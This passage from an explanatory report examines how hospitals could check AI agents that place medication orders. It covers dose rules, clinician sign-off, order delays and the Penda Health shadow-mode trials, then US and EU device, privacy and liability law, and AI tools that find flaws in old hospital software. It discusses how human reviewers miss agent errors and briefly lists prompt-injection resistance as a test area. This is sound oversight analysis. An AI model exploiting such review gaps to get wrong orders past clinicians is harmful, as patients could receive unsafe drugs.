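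|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose rules | Extreme doses and known conflicts between drugs | Ordinary doses that are wrong for this patient | A blocked order never takes effect |
| Clinician's signature | Orders that do not suit a patient the clinician knows | Plausible errors in a draft that looks complete | Yes, until the patient receives the drug |
| Delay before release | Errors that somebody notices within minutes | Errors that nobody is looking for | Yes, during the delay |
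| Trial run without effect | Frequent errors, before they reach anyone | Rare errors, and the effects of the agent's own orders | There is nothing to undo |
| AI that only warns | Clinicians' oversights | Anything the clinician ignores | The AI places no order, and staff can cancel the clinician's until the patient receives the drug |

Fixed rules work only if the hospital turns them on. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, on unsafe orders for fictitious patients. With every rule on, it caught 94%. In the 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019, it caught an average of 61% to 69%, depending on the year, and around 80% of excessive doses. The difference came mostly from local choices about which warnings to show, and almost none of it was explained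 by the make of the hospital's record system.

Hospitals turn warnings off partly to reduce alert fatigue. An agent does not get tired, so a hospital could apply the full set of rules to an agent's orders and send any warnings back to it. Hard limits still need an exception for unusual patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, describes a warning that was nearly impossible to override and delayed needed treatment for four patients.

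The evidence on physicians' signatures as a check is mixed. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that offered physicians a ready-made order for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. When physicians accepted the order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so signing was often a separate decision. But they also signed some mistaken orders and later cancelled eight as errors, four of them after the patient pointed out the mistake.

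Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the reviewer has to follow the agent's many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three experiments, outside medicine, in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's actions, they missed small but important errors. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that experience may not protect physicians much either.

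A delay gives people time to notice their own mistakes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) covers 21.4 million orders placed in one year at a large New York health system. Within 30 minutes, clinicians withdrew 1.8% of all orders (more than 1,000 a day) and nearly 5% of drug orders. In more than 20,000 cases, they then reordered the same drug at a different dose. Not every withdrawal is an error, but the paper cites an earlier study which found that 66% of drug orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors.

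A delay alone probably wouldn't do as much for an agent's orders. A physician may remember the patient's kidney function while walking to the next bed, but an agent that has finished its task doesn't reconsider it unless someone prompts it to. Little is known even about how people catch these errors, according to *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*. Spector and colleagues' measure also excludes computer-generated orders, so a hospital would have to adapt it before using it on an agent.

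A delay is therefore useful mainly as time for another check. In the earlier heparin example, the agent overlooked that a blood sample was taken before the last dose change. If the record system held the new order for 20 minutes, a rule could compare the two times and a nurse could cancel the order before the pump changed the dose. The hospital could not hold urgent orders this way, even though they are often the most dangerous.

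### Trial runs and warnings at Penda Health

The best evidence on AI in routine care comes from a tool that cannot place orders. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

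*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to half of its officers. Physicians graded a sample of the notes without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. However, the tool also prompted officers to write longer notes, and because the physicians graded only the notes, part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

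For officers without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", producing warnings that nobody saw. A hospital could test an ordering agent the same way, by logging its orders without carrying them out and comparing them with what physicians ordered. By the rule of three, 3,000 orders without a serious error would put the rate of such errors below about one in 1,000. But this test cannot show how the agent responds to the results of its own orders. If the agent orders more heparin than the physician does, the next blood result still reflects the physician's dose.

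Hiding warnings can also harm patients. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the group without access to the tool. It had produced several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been prevented if the officer had seen and followed the warnings. Anyone running a trial like this should decide beforehand which hidden warnings are serious enough to reveal.

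Shadow mode showed that displaying a red warning was not enough to get it resolved. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached officers and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Visits with the tool were also longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, and a crowded clinic may not have the extra time.

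A later randomised trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain the difference. The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though it was too small to detect rare harms. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so better decisions could have lowered the failure rate only slightly.

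Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573.

These figures can be used to argue for or against letting AI act. If the software had carried out all 1,000 recommendations itself, nobody could have ignored the 918 good ones, but 42 patients might have received something unsafe or inappropriate, with no officer able to refuse it. One bad action in 24 is far too many for a drug that staff cannot take back, but it might be acceptable for a repeat blood pressure reading or another blood test.

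## What the law makes manufacturers and hospitals prove

American manufacturers have to prove a lot to regulators about the pump that delivers a drug, but often nothing about the software that sets the dose to be ordered. A hypothetical order shows where these duties start and stop. An AI agent reads a patient's blood results, lowers the heparin from 18 to 15 units per kilogram per hour and submits the change as an active order. The record system checks the order, a pharmacist approves it, a nurse presses "accept" and the pump slows.

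| Step | Main American rule | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the dose | Device law, if the agent is a medical device | The manufacturer, that it is safe and effective; if it is not a device, nobody |
| The record checks the order | Mostly exempt from device law | Nobody has to show the FDA that the warnings work |
| The pharmacist and nurse accept it | State licensing and malpractice law | Staff and hospital, usually after harm, that they took reasonable care |
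| The pump delivers the drug | Device law, including section 524B | The manufacturer, before sale, that the pump is safe and reasonably secure |
| The network carries the data | HIPAA Security Rule | The hospital, that it protects patients' information |

### The pump

A manufacturer usually gets permission to sell a new pump by filing an application called a 510(k). The application shows that the pump is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective.

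Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act added security to what the manufacturer must show. Congress passed it in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), and it covers devices that run software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer needs a plan for finding and handling flaws after sale, including flaws that outsiders report. It must keep the device reasonably secure and supply patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also list the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device. According to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies*, breaking these rules is a prohibited act, not just a departure from FDA advice.

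The list of components lets a hospital check whether a newly reported flaw affects its pumps without having to analyse a pump, the way Rios and Ahmadi had to analyse a second-hand Pyxis cabinet. The list would have helped less with B. Braun's pump, because nobody had labelled the flaw in its open-source component as a security problem.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, explains what evidence the agency expects. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) calls this edition a minor update to match changed rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The recommendations are not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), but a manufacturer that ignores them has to convince the FDA's reviewers some other way.

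### How a risk file becomes a safety argument

Manufacturers organise much of their evidence around two international standards. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the unacceptable risks and checks that the reductions work. The results go into a risk file. IEC 62304 covers how the manufacturer develops and maintains the software. It sorts software by the worst injury a failure could contribute to, from class A (none) to class C (serious injury or death), and class C needs the most thorough documentation.

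For a heparin overdose, part of the file might look like this.

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence of events | A nurse types 81 instead of 18 and confirms it |
| Harm | Fatal bleeding |
| Control | A hard limit of 30 units per kilogram per hour |
| Software requirement | The pump refuses any dose above the hard limit (class C) |
| Evidence | Tests at 30 and 30.1, and a trial with nurses |
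| Remaining risk | Doses below the limit that are wrong for this patient |

An inspector can start with the fatal bleeding and follow the file to the test that is meant to prevent it. ISO 14971 also ranks the controls. Manufacturers should first design out the danger, then add protections such as a hard limit, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The dismissed warnings at UCSF support that ranking.

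The method is hard to apply to attacks because it depends on probability. Manufacturers can estimate the rate of typing errors from experience, but they have no comparable figures for attacks, and B. Braun's open letter shows how weak the result is when a company supplies its own figures. Since 2016, the FDA has advised manufacturers to rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw instead of inventing a probability, though they still have to decide which ratings are acceptable. An attacker can also defeat several controls at once. A manufacturer might count the hard limit and the pump's display as two protections in its risk file, but the altered tubing value got past both.

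Learned models pose a different problem because nobody can write a requirement for every chart an agent might read. A tester can show that the pump refuses an entry of 30.1, since that refusal is a written requirement. For an agent, the manufacturer has to rely on statistics from test cases, which have the same limits as in the testing of surgical robots. If the supplier then replaces the model, those statistics no longer apply to the software the hospital uses.

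Under IEC 62304, manufacturers classify software by assuming that it will fail and asking what would happen next. Applying this useful method to the agent means assuming that it will order a wrong dose and showing that something else will stop it. A high benchmark score doesn't help show this, because stopping the dose depends on the record's dose limits, the pharmacist and the nurse. All three may let a wrong dose through if it is within the usual range.

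### When clinical software is a medical device

The agent's developer has to do this work for the FDA only if the agent is a medical device, and the agency regulates just a subset of health-care AI that way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted several kinds of software, including the ordinary functions of a patient record. It also exempted software that advises clinicians, if the software meets four criteria set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

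1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA generally exempts warnings built into electronic health records from medical device regulation. The exemption covers allergy and drug-interaction warnings, as well as order sets for a clinician to choose from, provided that the clinician can see the reasoning. Nobody therefore has to show the agency that these warnings work or that hospitals leave them switched on.

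An agent that only drafts the heparin change might also be exempt from device rules. Blood results taken hours apart probably count as separate results and not a pattern, although the FDA describes a continuum between the two. The draft proposes a single dose, which used to count against exemption, but since January 2026 the FDA has said that it does not intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Whether that covers 15 units is debatable, because a physician might reasonably choose 14 or 16. The FDA also does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, partly because automation bias gets worse under pressure, so a draft order during a stroke would not qualify even if a routine heparin adjustment did.

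Small changes to a product can alter whether it counts as a device. Software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history can avoid the device rules, but if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device. The government can also issue a formal order to bring exempt software back under device law if the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

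### Does an agent that places orders fall inside?

There is a strong case that the imagined agent is a device because it places its order without a physician. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to a professional, but this agent acts before the pharmacist sees anything. The FDA also refuses to exempt software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency gave prescribing a drug and starting an order set as examples of "action-taking" functions in devices. Business groups seem to accept this in principle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to leave non-device software alone, but its own description of AI devices includes systems that can initiate clinical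 orders.

However, software that loses the exemption is a device only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and a supplier can argue that its agent is a general tool for filling in forms. Many hospitals already let nurses adjust heparin doses from a written protocol. If the agent only looks up the blood result in that protocol and enters the matching dose, its defenders can call the work clerical. It is also unclear who the manufacturer is when a hospital builds its own agent with a product such as Epic's Agent Factory. The FDA regulates products and largely leaves the practice of medicine to the states. Utah, for example, authorised Doctronic's trial of automatic prescription renewals.

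The FDA has not settled which agentic systems count as devices. It has said that some may be and others not, depending on what they do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In January it revised its guidance on decision support without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of that size. A court might read the exemption more broadly than the agency does. Critics of the previous guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

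The wording of the law better supports treating the heparin agent as a device, because the agent decides a treatment for a particular patient. The argument that its work is clerical holds only if it adds nothing to the protocol, and a hospital has little need for a language model that only looks up numbers in a table. But a physician's signature may take the agent outside device law without making the patient much safer, so suppliers have a reason to keep the signature in the process even if physicians barely read what they sign.

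### An insulin agent that the FDA cleared

UpDoc, an insulin-dosing system for adults with type 2 diabetes, is a useful precedent. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and UpDoc replies with the next dose. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company calls it the first FDA-cleared agentic platform in which language models interact with patients.

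The language model does not choose the dose. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products through FDA review.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists no clinical study. The company compared the product with d-Nav, an earlier insulin system. It also submitted software tests, a risk analysis, security documents and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

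The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make certain changes later without a new application, such as adding languages and insulin products or changing the highest dose clinicians can set. After any change, the software must pass every automated test and make no errors in converting units. The dosing must also stay deterministic, so that the same readings always produce the same dose. A heparin agent could meet these conditions if its doses came from a fixed protocol, but a developer could hardly promise the same if a language model chose the doses.

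AI devices often lack a clinical study. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA has authorised, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

### Tests before sale or monitoring afterwards

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Under the approach it describes, the agency would rate each device function by how independently the function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. An agent that changes heparin doses by itself would probably rank high on both scales.

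Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten areas these could cover, including dosing by weight and kidney function, converting units, resisting prompt injection and, for agents, stopping for human input before an irreversible action. Developers would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. This could involve a review of past cases, a silent trial like the one at Penda Health, or a randomised trial.

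The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the model changes. That is a good argument for frequent failures, but a poor one for those that are rare and serious. If clinicians review a random 1% of an agent's orders, they will miss about 99 of every 100 dangerous ones, and the patient may already have received the drug by the time they review the other.

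None of this is policy yet. The FDA's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed's The MedTech Conference* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA officials told manufacturers in October to watch for guidance on generative AI.

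### What hospitals must protect and report

The main federal security rule for hospitals, the Security Rule under the American health-privacy law HIPAA, requires them to keep electronic patient data confidential, accurate and available. This includes protecting against an intruder who changes a patient's recorded weight, but an AI agent that orders the wrong dose from correct data does not violate the rule.

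In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals would have to encrypt patient data, install available critical patches within 15 days and be able to restore essential systems within 72 hours. Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) warned that the change could be "transformational". The department has since reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date of its final decision from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that the department still means to finish at least part of the proposal. But Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes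 that such dates are only planning estimates. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

The proposal is far from current practice. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a critical update, according to Siemens Healthineers, and Monadnock Community Hospital had no date for a full recovery more than three weeks after its outage began. Many small hospitals could not comply without outside money. The existing rule, however, lets a hospital decide that some safeguards, including encryption, are not reasonable in its circumstances.

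Reporting duties depend on what went wrong. A hospital has up to 60 days to notify the government and patients after discovering a breach that exposed the data of 500 or more people. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, once CISA's rule takes effect. If a medical device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

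If the agent is not legally a device, the device-reporting rule does not cover a fatal order it placed. Many states require hospitals to report deaths from errors, but Vanderbilt did not report Charlene Murphey's death. Two hospitals could therefore each have an unexplained overdose from the same agent and not learn of the other's.

### Who is liable for an agent's order?

A patient injured by the heparin order could sue the hospital and its staff for failing to take reasonable care, or the developer for selling a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer could also argue that a pharmacist and a nurse had both accepted the order. The contract between the hospital and the developer may shift the cost from one to the other. FDA clearance would probably not protect the developer. The Supreme Court has held that the agency's most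 demanding form of approval blocks many lawsuits under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally does not.

Groups representing hospitals and physicians want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for faults inside the model, which no pharmacist can inspect, but weaker for the hospital's own decisions, such as switching off dose rules or letting the agent place active orders. The FDA also does not award damages, so courts or legislatures would still have to divide the responsibility.

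The fairest way to divide responsibility would be by who could have prevented the error. If the agent missed that a blood sample was older than the last dose change, the developer should answer for that mistake and the hospital for having no rule that compared the two times. In practice, the nurse who pressed "accept" may be the easiest person to blame, as RaDonda Vaught was. To show what happened, the hospital would need to have kept the data the agent read, the model version and the order exactly as the agent submitted it.

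### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

A drafting agent would be more likely to fall under device law in the European Union, which has no close equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software whose errors could cause serious harm or death is in a higher class, which would probably include a heparin agent.

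The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but most do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the European Parliament. The second date applies to medical devices. As of December 2026, the manufacturer of a heparin agent would therefore have to satisfy device law but not yet the AI Act's high-risk rules.

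Machinery makers won an exemption from direct application of the AI Act, but medical device makers did not and will probably have to follow both the Act and medical device law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, however, that the amendments allow later legislation to limit overlapping duties. That could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice.

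European liability law is also clearer about software. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, and to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. A manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by a missing security update.

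### Old devices and flaws that AI finds

Section 524B covers applications submitted since March 2023. A pump cleared in 2017 can stay on the ward without a list of components or any promise of patches, unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new review. Hospitals often keep pumps for ten years or more, and suppliers may stop supporting the software inside them well before then.

*If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, an interview by Zorz (2026) with Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, gives the usual remedy in its title. In practice, that mostly means isolating old devices on the network, as B. Braun and CareFusion advised for their own products. But a pump that takes its settings from the patient record has to stay connected to some server, and an intruder who controls that server can still reach the pump.

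AI is making it much faster to find flaws in old software. In October 2026, Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide, but it did not name the vendor (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). That month, another AI system took three hours and 49 minutes to find four flaws in EPICS, which controls equipment in physics laboratories (The IT Nerd, 2026, *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*). The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Like hospitals, these laboratories delay updates to avoid stopping work.

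Roland Lindsey of Finite State told The IT Nerd that most software and firmware contains undetected flaws that let an outsider run commands, and that "detection is now trivial". Finite State sells security services to device manufacturers, so it benefits from that view, but the EPICS result supports it. Manufacturers can use the same tools on their own products before anyone else does.

Finding flaws faster helps patients only if hospitals also install patches faster. The average number of known, unpatched flaws equals the rate of discovery times the average time each flaw stays unpatched. If a hospital learns of one critical flaw a month in its equipment and takes 491 days to patch it, about 16 are unpatched at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a month and patching takes just as long, the number rises to about 160. The hospital would not need ten times as many updates, because one update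 can fix many flaws, but an intruder would have far more known flaws to choose from.

The FDA seems to have said little publicly about this problem in 2026. The manufacturer Siemens Healthineers is working on the delay in patching, in a government-funded project with $6.9 million for its first phase. Hodson reports that the project will simulate a hospital's equipment, patients and staff to find which flaws to fix first and when an update would disrupt care least. The project could help hospitals install existing patches sooner, but if a manufacturer has stopped writing patches for a device, the hospital still has to isolate or replace it.
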